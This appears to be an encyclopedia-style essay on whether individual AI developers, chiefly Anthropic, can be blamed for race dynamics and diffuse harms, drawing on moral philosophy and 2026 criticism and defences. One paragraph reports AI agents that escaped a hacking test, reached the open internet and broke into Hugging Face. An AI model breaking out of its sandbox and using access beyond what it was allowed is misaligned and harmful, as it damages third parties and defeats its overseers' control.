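# Public criticism of AI developers for collectively produced harms

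## Harms that many companies produce together, and what it means to blame one of them

Some harms that critics attribute to artificial intelligence (AI) companies come from several companies at once. The main example is the race to build more powerful systems. Each developer moves faster because its rivals might get ahead, and the resulting danger falls on everyone, including people who have never used any of the products. Critics still often name one company. Moral philosophers and legal scholars have long asked whether a single company can deserve blame for something that many companies bring about together. During 2026 critics put this question to AI developers, and most of all to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

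A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. In late 2026 the leaders are close together. Anthropic released two models on 9 November, and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* covered new models from both OpenAI and Google later that month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

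Leaders of competing AI companies say they would rather go slower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warned in September of a commercially driven race to the bottom and wrote that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But the companies see risks in slowing down before their rivals do. Anthropic had argued in June that a slowdown would be good, but could make everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors catch up", as quoted in Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*. OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and it said its own September pause in training had a "real competitive cost", according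 to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Both companies have slowed somewhat on their own, though they continue to compete. Anthropic put off pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

### Collectively produced harm, race dynamics and diffuse risk

A *collectively produced harm* is a harm or risk that several actors produce together and that none of them would produce, or could prevent, alone. Critics accuse AI companies of producing two different kinds.

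*Race dynamics* are the pressure on each developer to move faster or take fewer precautions because its rivals might get ahead. Suppose a company plans three months of safety tests for a new model, learns that a competitor will launch next month, and cuts the tests to three weeks. The competitor notices and trims the tests for its own next model, so both companies end up testing less even though neither wanted to.

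Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, has two simple models of such a situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does best by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had slowed. Each company's favorite outcome is to race while the other slows, followed by both slowing, then both racing, and last, slowing while the other races. An assurance game swaps the first two outcomes, so each company likes a joint slowdown best and races only because it fears that the other will.

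The companies' public statements describe an assurance game, in which each would slow down if it knew the others would. If the statements are true, reliable information about rivals' actions would solve much of the problem. If some company would in fact speed ahead of rivals that had slowed, only enforcement would hold it back, and it gives up nothing by promising to slow when everyone else does. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* raises roughly this suspicion when it describes Anthropic's first conditional pledge as one the company would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse. Outsiders cannot tell from a company's essays which outcome it really prefers. Amodei himself has concluded that voluntary steps are not enough and that only law can secure general compliance, as UA.News reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

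*Diffuse risk* is a risk spread so widely over people or causes that no particular victim's harm can be traced to a particular company. One example is the erosion of trust in what people read. Several companies sell systems that write fluent text, millions of customers use them, and some of the output is false or poses as the work of a person. A reader who stops believing product reviews, and later local news, has been harmed, but she could not say which model wrote the text responsible, and probably no single text was. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) argue in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* that many harms arise from many AI systems influencing social and economic life together and over time. They add that engineers tend to look at single products and the physical harm these may cause, which makes such harms easy to miss.

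These harms arise in different ways, which matters for blame. Companies' contributions to the loss of trust add up, and each would do a small amount of damage even if the other companies had never existed. In a race, a company does much of its damage by changing what its rivals do.

Some harms have one evident source. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a hacking benchmark, with reduced safety limits, when the agents found a software flaw, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They took more than 17,000 actions over a few days, according to Townhall's *AI Insider Says 'Superintelligence' Could Wipe Out Humanity by 2030* (2026). The victim was identifiable, and the agents were indisputably OpenAI's, though people can argue about how careless the company was. A race among AI companies could also end in an accident like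 this on a far larger scale. One company's system would have caused the accident, but all of the companies might have contributed to the haste behind it.

### Cause, culpability, liability and duty

"Anthropic is responsible for the race" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support the others. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the senses of the word, drawing on a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

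The weakest sense is causal. Porter and colleagues ask only that an actor be *a* cause of the outcome, not the sole or most important one. They suggest the NESS test (necessary element of a sufficient set), under which an actor is a cause if some set of conditions was enough to bring about the outcome but would not have been enough without the actor's contribution. Suppose company C will cut its safety tests if at least one rival is within three months of it, and both A and B are that close. Without A, C would still cut the tests because of B, so A is not a *but-for cause*, one without which the harm would not have happened. But A's closeness and C's policy were together sufficient, and A was necessary to that pair, so A passes the NESS test, as does B. A company can therefore be a cause of reckless haste that would have occurred without it. The test is easy to pass, though, and chip suppliers,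 investors and paying customers probably pass it as well.

*Culpability* means deserving blame, which requires more than helping to cause a harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, on which an agent is to blame for a harm that it caused through faulty action. The law classes faulty actions as intentional, reckless or negligent. Nobody supposes that AI companies intend a catastrophe, so the usual charge is recklessness, which means knowingly running an unjustified risk. The signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement, an open letter of November 2026, applied that word to Anthropic, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Amodei had himself written in September that building AI too fast is reckless. He and the signatories share this standard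 but disagree about whether Anthropic's conduct is reckless.

Legal *liability* is exposure to a penalty or to an order to pay, and it does not always require culpability. Some laws make a manufacturer pay for a defective product however careful it was, and Cooper and colleagues note that a party may be held liable for a harm because of its wealth or its place in a hierarchy. A company may also behave badly and owe nothing, because no law covers the harm or because victims cannot show which company harmed them. Cooper and colleagues count manipulation among the harms that the law does not yet recognise.

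In the remaining, forward-looking sense, a company may have a *duty to help put things right* whether or not it did anything wrong, because of its role or because it is well placed to help. A developer that had added little to the flood of false text might still have a duty to give the public its best tool for detecting such text. Porter and colleagues hold that a responsibility of this sort should be clear, suited to its context, achievable for whoever bears it, and compatible with their other duties. No single developer can have a duty to end the race, since none could achieve that alone, but each can have a duty to publish its safety methods, let inspectors in, or support a law that would bind it along with its rivals.

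### The problem of many hands

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, named the *problem of many hands* in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. He observed that because many officials contribute in many ways to what a government does, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued that individuals stay responsible for their own contributions, in proportion to what they did and could have known. He rejected putting all the responsibility on whoever is at the top, however little that person knew, or assigning it to the group as a whole, which leaves no individual answerable.

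Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to computing in her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. Programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff had all contributed to how the machine was built and used. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, list many hands as one of the four barriers to accountability that she identified. The others were the habit of treating software bugs as nobody's fault, the use of the computer as a scapegoat, and the industry's practice of claiming ownership of its software while disclaiming liability for it. She feared that no one would answer for the harms that occurred, sometimes out of honest puzzlement and sometimes to avoid blame.

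The problem arises both within AI companies and between them. Schiff and colleagues describe how engineers may see their job as the quality of a particular product while managers see theirs as revenue, leaving no one responsible for the wider effects on society. A firm can give someone that responsibility, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have no common chief executive who could do the same for the race between them.

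### The company as something one can blame

Many philosophers think that a company itself can bear blame. If it could not, criticism of "Anthropic" would be shorthand for criticism of some of its staff. Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation has an internal decision structure, which consists of offices and their powers, together with rules that determine which acts count as the corporation's own. On his account, this structure combines what many people want and do into a decision that the company makes for its own reasons, even if nobody on the board personally held those reasons.

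Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), supported a similar conclusion with a puzzle about voting. Imagine a board of three whose policy is to release a model only if it is both safe to use and secure against theft. The first member thinks it is both, the second thinks it is safe but not secure, and the third thinks it is secure but not safe. Two members think the model is safe and two think it is secure, but two oppose release. A board that followed the majority on every question would therefore contradict itself. To be consistent, it must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject, so its view is not just a tally of theirs. List and Pettit think a group is fit to be held responsible when it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and weigh the options, and controls which one it takes. Frontier developers seem to meet these conditions. They publish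 risk assessments, and Anthropic's decision to postpone its next training run shows that it can choose to wait.

Opponents of this view include Manuel Velasquez, who argued in 1983 that only the human beings who carry out an act can be to blame for it. Porter and colleagues take a middle position, treating institutions as moral agents but holding that this agency reduces to that of the people inside them. The middle position is enough for most criticism of AI developers, since a critic can fault a company's policy without first settling what companies are.

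A critic who blames a company cannot automatically blame everyone who works there. In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a public statement called Pacing the Frontier. Of its 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI, according to the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*. A company can do things that hundreds of its employees publicly worry about. How much an employee shares in the company's fault depends on what that person knew, did and could have refused to do.

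### The forms that criticism takes

Cooper and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain itself, and the forum may question it, judge it and perhaps impose sanctions. Journalists, advocacy groups and elected officials can belong to a forum. Most public critics of AI companies meet only part of this definition, because they can question and judge a company but cannot make it reply, though companies sometimes do. When the policy advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of charges against Anthropic in October 2026, including its vast purchases of computing power, Amodei answered at length with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

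Open letters are the most familiar form of this criticism, and their targets differ. The MisAnthropic Statement names one company. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) targets a "race to replace" people in which companies generally take part. A 2025 statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, whoever builds it. The institute also publishes letter grades for developers' safety practices.

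Employees can resign in public. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner and former OpenAI researcher William Saunders testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024. Protesters have gathered outside company offices, and one held a hunger strike in front of Anthropic's in 2025.

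Journalism and published commentary reach the most people. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted much of Amodei's diagnosis but objected to leaving the remedy to him. Some campaigners target individuals. Wright (2026) interviewed Holly Elmore of the protest group PauseAI US about her campaign of calling people out, and they spent part of the conversation discussing whether one Anthropic employee was a bad person. Accusing an employee is different from accusing the firm and requires separate evidence.

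### Where the views divide

Much of the dispute is about how Anthropic affects other companies, which depends on what they would have done if it had stayed out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field. But he argues that Anthropic's example still pulls other companies towards safer practice, and that a company run on his plan can leave the world at less risk than if it did not exist. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing leads its rivals to race too, and that the practices it spreads fall far short of what the danger requires.

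If the harm would be much the same without a particular company, it remains open whether that company is innocent or whether joining a reckless enterprise is wrong anyway. Other writers focus on the governments that set the rules rather than on the companies. Karpf argues that regulation shapes what the market rewards. In September, the US and Chinese governments both rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown.

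People also disagree about when criticism is fair and whether it does any good. A true charge can still be unfair if the critic spares others who did the same or is partly to blame, and even a fair charge can fail to help. If the company that talks most about safety is criticized the most, its rivals may learn either to keep their promises or to avoid making any.

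## The view that developers are culpable for joining the race

Some critics hold that a company does wrong by joining the race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), whatever its rivals do. The best-known attack of this kind in 2026 was on Anthropic. On 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading, a group of scientists, legal scholars and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a three-sentence text in which they reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

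### Who signed, and why they named one company

The sponsor was the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco. CAIS said in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had joined a coalition of prominent figures, and in its newsletter soon afterwards, *AISN #86*, that it had led the effort. At least 80 people had signed by the time The National covered the launch, and CAIS soon counted more than 1,000.

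The signatories disagree about almost everything else. Joep Meindertsma, the founder of the protest group PauseAI, and Andrea Miotti, who runs the advocacy group ControlAI, want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence. Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos, and George Hotz, the founder of comma.ai, want AI to advance faster. Other signatories include Nobel laureates in economics and physics, several Fields medalists and the novelist Joanne Harris. A few have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic (Exame, *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'*, 2026). Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told reporters that the coalition was united by a perceived contradiction between Anthropic's talk of safety and its pursuit of ever more powerful systems.

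People who want AI to advance faster can hardly think that building it fast is wrong in itself. Their quarrel with Anthropic is probably more about control. In July, Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign an open letter led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The letter supported a permissive policy towards open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A commentator in The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* concluded that the company's warnings about such models were a cover for wanting to control the technology. The breadth of the list is therefore good evidence that people with very different outlooks distrust Anthropic's account of itself, but much weaker evidence that they all think joining the race is wrong.

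Some critics of Anthropic stayed off the list. Exame reports that the researcher Nathan Lambert thought the text was too strong, and that Hendrycks said some organisations agreed with it privately but feared harming their relationships or losing funding. That fear is plausible, because Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares and much AI safety work depends on such donors.

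The signatories explain in the preamble why they name one company. They write that Anthropic and its rivals are all racing, but that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends. This is a complaint about candour, and it would hold even if Anthropic were racing no harder than anyone else. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety adds a logically independent complaint about Anthropic's contribution to the race. It argues that by concentrating on models that write code, Anthropic has pushed recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build more capable AI with little human work) more aggressively than any other company.

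The signatories include four philosophers known for their work on blame, power or shared wrongdoing. R. Jay Wallace has argued that holding people responsible means holding them to demands, and that resentment is fitting when they breach those demands. Niko Kolodny has written about why people object to being subject to someone else's power. Jeff McMahan has argued that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause act wrongly even if their state orders them to. Christopher Kutz wrote *Complicity* (2000), about individuals' responsibility for what groups do. By signing, the four endorsed only the text of the statement, which contains no theory of shared blame.

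### The charges

Anthropic is accused of racing towards a danger it warns of, and both halves of the charge rest on its own words. The company has warned that full recursive self-improvement "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that the filing for its share sale described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, which may give the company an advantage over competitors. Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Nathan Calvin's list of charges, which thezvi reproduces, adds an in-house chip team and deals for $500 billion worth of computing power. This shows that Anthropic is hurrying, but someone can warn of a danger and still work on it without contradiction, as virologists do when they grow dangerous viruses to make vaccines.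 The charge of inconsistency succeeds only if Anthropic's haste conflicts with its warning, and Amodei argues in defence that a careful company has to stay near the front.

*Using safety as a brand.* The signatories say that Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. The company does promote that reputation. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that when a researcher resigned in protest in September, a spokesperson claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". That claim compares Anthropic with its rivals, whereas "not a safe AI company" is an absolute judgment. Both could be true, because the safest company in an industry may still be unsafe. The branding misleads people only if they take the comparison as an assurance of safety, which an investor or a new recruit might well do.

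*Quietly weakening its pledges.* In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. "Quietly" is a poor description, because the company published the change and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, defended it in an interview with Time, as Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* recounts. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz considers the change a broken promise that people had relied on, but thanks the company for admitting it in advance.

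*Lobbying for self-serving regulation.* CAIS says that Anthropic resisted the California bill SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act and the AEGIS Act, and that it privately favours letting federal rules override state ones. Exame finds the record more mixed. Anthropic proposed changes to SB 1047 and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but never formally supported it. In 2025 it publicly backed SB 53, a California law that requires companies to disclose their safety practices.

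More recent evidence comes from a draft federal bill that leaked in the autumn after Anthropic circulated it to a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company wanted only a narrow override of state law, in exchange for a strong national standard, and would revise the wording. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft contained no such standard. The episode supports the claim that Anthropic was willing to trade away state rules for too little. It is harder to establish that Anthropic did so to benefit itself, since a company that wanted some federal law to pass might have offered the same compromise.

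*Amassing power for the greater good.* The Week's *Anthropic*, a press round-up, cites Nitasha Tiku's reporting in The Washington Post that Amodei often describes to his staff a future in which AI companies have the power of nation-states. A former employee told her that many colleagues consider it responsible for the firm to acquire more power because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) infers from the company's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then use whatever lead it has to do safety research before going further. The signatories object that a private company is acquiring the means to decide matters that affect everyone, and that its good intentions, which they need not deny, do not give it the authority to do so.

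The complaints about branding, broken pledges and lobbying could all be valid even if Anthropic had no competitors, so only the charges of racing and amassing power bear on whether it is wrong to join the race.

### What Soares, Coxon and the campaigners add

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and another signatory, published a more cautious argument the following day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He writes that he is not sure whether a company may build a technology that threatens everyone's life because it would do so more safely than its competitors. But he is sure that whoever does this also takes on "an even greater responsibility to do everything in your power" to change the circumstances.

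The argument is that the companies' usual excuse gives them duties. A ferry captain might say he must sail an overloaded boat because, if he refuses, a worse captain will take the same passengers. He may be right, but if he means it, he will press the harbour authority to ban overloaded boats, including his own, and tell the passengers plainly how likely they are to drown. If he did neither and advertised his ferry as the safe one, his excuse would count for much less. Soares thinks Anthropic resembles a captain who behaves this way. He cites a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to an answer when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

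One evasive interview is weak evidence, and Amodei has also published long essays asking for laws that would slow his own company. No one can literally do everything in their power, so a more reasonable version of the duty would grow with the danger a company takes on and with its influence over the rules, both of which are very large for a frontier developer. Soares proposes that the United States and China set up international supervision of the most advanced chips, so that no company or country can press ahead alone. By his standard, the draft federal bill counts against Anthropic, whatever the company's motive, if it asked for less than it believed the danger required.

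Jacob Coxon, whose resignation in September prompted Anthropic's claim about its safeguards, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", the Associated Press reported, and that each cares more about beating its competitors than about safety. In comments quoted by Fortune (2026), he said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would behave as responsibly.

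If Coxon is right about both workforces, this difference makes OpenAI's fault closer to negligence and Anthropic's closer to recklessness, which the law usually treats as worse. But he was describing staff, and OpenAI's leaders can hardly claim to be unaware of the danger. Its chief executive has joined Anthropic's in warning that the most advanced models are dangerous and need regulation, as the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) notes. Coxon's testimony carries some weight because he worked at both companies and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, but it is still one person's judgment of what thousands of colleagues believe.

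The campaign groups direct most of their demands at governments. PauseAI calls for an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until they can be built safely and under democratic control. ControlAI proposed in *A Narrow Path* (2024) that governments ban the development of superintelligence for twenty years. A government could adopt either policy without deciding that any company deserved blame. But the groups' leaders signed a statement that calls one company reckless, so they evidently do not think governments' failure to act excuses the developers.

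David Krueger, a machine learning researcher in Montreal who founded the nonprofit Evitable and also signed, rejects that excuse. In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, transcribed by openparliament.ca, he commended the companies' leaders for acknowledging the danger. He thinks they are frightened of what they are building and would like somebody to defuse the race, but mistakenly believe that nobody can. He argued that the race could not continue at anything like its present pace without huge numbers of chips and the energy to run them. He listed "If we don't do it, somebody else will" among the companies' motives, alongside money and, for some people in the industry, a wish to see AI replace humanity. If Krueger is right about chips, a company that tells the public the race is unstoppable helps to keep it going.

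### The argument from recklessness and lack of consent

These critics start from different places, but their case against a frontier developer can be put as a single argument.

1. The company believes that the technology it is building carries a grave risk to everyone.
2. It knowingly adds to that risk.
3. The people who bear the risk have not consented to it.
4. Its rivals' wrongdoing does not license its own.
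5. Nothing else justifies its running the risk.

If all five premises are true, the company is reckless and therefore culpable. The critics rarely state the last premise, but they need it, because recklessness means running an *unjustified* risk. Surgeons knowingly run grave risks, but they aren't reckless when those risks are justified.

The first premise applies to developers other than Anthropic. On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Their complaint quotes leading figures at all five companies acknowledging severe threats, according to the Center for AI Safety. The premise also applies to a chief executive who calls the chance of disaster "not all that high", because even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The argument would exclude only a company whose leaders sincerely thought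 the danger negligible, and critics could still call those leaders negligent for not having looked harder.

A developer can add to the risk in two ways. It may build a system that escapes control, and it may give its rivals a reason to hurry. The developer can reply that its rivals would have hurried anyway, though how much they would have is an empirical question. That reply is weaker against the direct risk from the developer's own system. If two drivers speed through the same village, each endangers the villagers, whether or not the other is speeding too. Amodei mainly disputes this second premise, claiming that a careful developer lowers the total risk even though its own systems carry some.

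The premise about consent needs some care, because requiring consent from everyone put at risk would forbid most of modern life, including driving and opening chemical plants. In 2003, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more workable test, under which exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving roughly passes this test, because the people whom drivers endanger mostly benefit from roads themselves, and governments license drivers and require them to carry insurance.

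Frontier AI does much worse on this test. A farmer in Bolivia who has never used Claude bears the same risk of extinction as an Anthropic shareholder, with far less to gain. She cannot move away from the risk, and she has no vote in the country that could regulate the company. A defender might reply that AI could cure her children's diseases, and that elected governments have so far chosen to let development continue. The first reply may show that the gamble is in her interest, but not that she has agreed to it. The second has some force in the United States, but less for citizens of countries that had no part in the decision, and it is weaker still if companies help shape the rules that are supposed to express public consent.

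In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams gave a famous illustration of the claim that a rival's wrongdoing does not justify one's own. He imagined George, a chemist who badly needs a job and is offered one at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue it with more zeal. If only outcomes matter, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what we fail to prevent others from doing. The case resembles the founding of a safety-minded AI company, except that the company may go on to build the most powerful technology in its field.

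Williams accepted that outcomes sometimes matter. In a companion example, he conceded that a traveller is probably right to shoot one hostage if that is the only way to save nineteen others. The fourth premise is therefore sound only in a modest form. OpenAI's recklessness does not by itself permit Anthropic to be reckless, but what OpenAI will do can still be relevant to whether Anthropic's conduct is justified, just as an armed neighbour is relevant to whether a country may arm.

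The dispute comes down mostly to the second and fifth premises, and to who should bear the burden of proof. A mountaineer who risks only her own life does not need to convince anyone else that the odds are good, but a company that risks other people's lives without their consent owes them a justification they can examine and challenge. Its private confidence that it is more careful than its rivals is not enough. On this point the critics' case is strong, even if Amodei turns out to be right about the total risk.

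### Whether rivals can be complicit with each other

The argument above blames a company for the risk it adds itself. Kutz's *Complicity* offers a way to hold it accountable for more. His best-known example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many planes took part that the city would have burned whether or not any particular crew had flown. If people were accountable only for the difference they made, no airman would be accountable for the destruction, and neither would anyone else who had played a small part.

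Kutz replaces that idea with what he calls the complicity principle. The basis of accountability is intentional participation, so I am accountable for the wrong that others do or the harm that they cause when I intentionally take part in it. The object of accountability is the joint result, so I am accountable for what we do together, regardless of the difference I actually make. An airman participates in this sense if he intends to do his part in the raid, even if he does not want civilians to die. Kutz adds that the fitting response depends on who is responding. Survivors of the raid may resent an airman in a way that a distant historian may not, and the airman may owe acknowledgment or repair.

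This account fits the people inside one company well. An engineer at Anthropic or Google who improves a small part of a training system intends to help build the next model, and she is still accountable even if it would have appeared on the same day without her. The account may also fit an investor who buys shares to help a company get ahead.

This account fits rival companies much less well. Anthropic does not intend to do its part in a project that it shares with OpenAI. Each would be glad if the other gave up, whereas the bomber crews wanted one another to arrive. Competitors do sometimes share a plan. Two drivers who agree to race down a public street intend to hold the race together, and either can be complicit if the other hits a pedestrian. But AI developers compete without ever having agreed to hold a contest.

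Kutz recognised that many harms occur without a joint plan, such as air pollution from millions of motorists. He thought accountability in such cases has a weaker basis, which lies in what people's conduct expresses about them and in the way of life they share. In his view, a motorist should care about the damage and support a remedy, but she is not accountable for all of it in the way an airman is accountable for a bombing raid he takes part in.

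Frontier developers fall between the motorists and the bomber crews. There are only a few of them, and they watch each other closely. Each developer cites its rivals' speed as a reason for its own and knows that its rivals will do the same, whereas a motorist does not drive because other people do. When Anthropic tells investors that Claude is helping it to move ahead, it can predict that OpenAI will read the filing and try to catch up. The developers' actions are therefore connected, though they do not amount to a shared plan. A person who keeps provoking a neighbour known to have a temper bears some responsibility for the fight, even if the two never agreed to have one.

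The best answer is therefore that a developer is responsible for the risk from its own systems and for the haste it could foresee provoking in others, but is not complicit in everything its rivals do. It also shares the duty Soares describes to change the circumstances. On Kutz's account, a developer's own employees are more deeply implicated in what it does than a rival such as OpenAI is, even though each employee has far less influence over the race.

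## The view that a careful developer is right to compete

Dario Amodei agrees with his critics that frontier AI is dangerous, but he thinks a careful company does more good by competing than by staying out. He makes this argument mainly in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and in its sequel, published on 30 November. If he is right, his critics are wrong to call Anthropic reckless, because it is taking one risk to reduce a larger one.

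### Why a safety-minded company builds AI at all

The defence starts from the claim that someone will build powerful AI whatever any one company does. In an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. He thought the method was so simple that powerful systems almost emerge by themselves from enough data and computing power. He expected authoritarian states to carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped, and he saw no way to make those states stop. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read this as a commitment to racing because others will go ahead regardless.

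By September, Amodei thought that companies could slow down after all, provided they did it together. Part of his explanation is that developers could now use the time well. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, and Amodei compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models a gold mine for such research and believes that an extra year or two of it could greatly reduce the risk. He still opposes a complete halt, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely.

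The last of these reasons matters most. Amodei thinks developers can change the chance of disaster, which some people treat as fixed. Whether a criminal can use a model to design a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installs and how well the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Careful developers can also use their own systems to defend against careless ones. Amodei writes that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

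Care almost certainly makes some difference, but it may not make enough. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without explaining why, that operational excellence and moderate caution will be enough. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei has also admitted his company understands only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside its models. A developer that understands so little of its models could still say that care makes them safer, but not that the remaining danger is very small.

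Amodei has personal reasons to care about AI's benefits. His father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so in his view abstaining would also harm people. This is a good reason for the world to want AI but a weaker one for Anthropic in particular to build it, because if powerful AI is coming anyway, most of the cures will come without Anthropic.

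The argument about authoritarian states has a similar gap. Chinese developers might well take the lead if every American company stopped, but if only Anthropic stopped, the lead would pass to OpenAI or Google. Fear of China is therefore a reason for some American company to compete, but not for any particular one to do so, unless that company treats China differently from its rivals. In an October reply to Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reproduces, Amodei wrote that as far as he knew, Anthropic was the only frontier company that refused to sell AI services to Chinese-controlled firms, including those that operate through other countries.

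### The race to the top

Amodei's reason for Anthropic itself to compete is what he calls the *race to the top*, in which a careful company shows by example that responsible practices are possible and competition pushes its rivals to adopt them. He stresses that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He argues that Anthropic can in this way lower the risk from models it did not build. Rivals can copy the safety techniques it publishes, and they may have to match its good practices to compete for staff. Its published analyses of risk can also help the public oversee the whole industry.

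Amodei's most concrete example is about hiring. When candidates join Anthropic because they admire one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that some candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give its rivals a false impression. The evidence is also Amodei's own recollection. Still, the mechanism is plausible, since companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, and hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the July statement in favour of pacing.

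The public record gives some support to the idea that a careful developer's example influences its competitors. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had been pressing the companies to publish such policies for its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was not the only cause.

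A more recent and clearer case came in September 2026, when Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work within the company with access like that of employees. Alberto describes how OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made the same commitment. A voluntary accord between the White House and leading AI companies then recommended similar steps. Mowshowitz considers the commitment excellent but finds that neither company has fully kept it, because both have trade secrets to protect. Rivals can evidently copy a promise quickly, and they may fall short of it in the same way.

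A race to the top rewards caution, so it works best where caution requires little sacrifice. Publishing a policy takes a company little effort and may attract several excellent recruits. Holding back a finished model for four months is a much larger sacrifice, and most customers will not prefer a company because its best model is unavailable. Anthropic has delayed a release like this at least once. Amodei told Calvin that the company had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime, it gave them to selected partners for defensive work. He estimates that the delay probably lost Anthropic a large part of a lead of several months. This is good evidence that the company will sometimes give up a competitive advantage for safety, but it does not show that its rivals will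 do the same when they have that much to lose.

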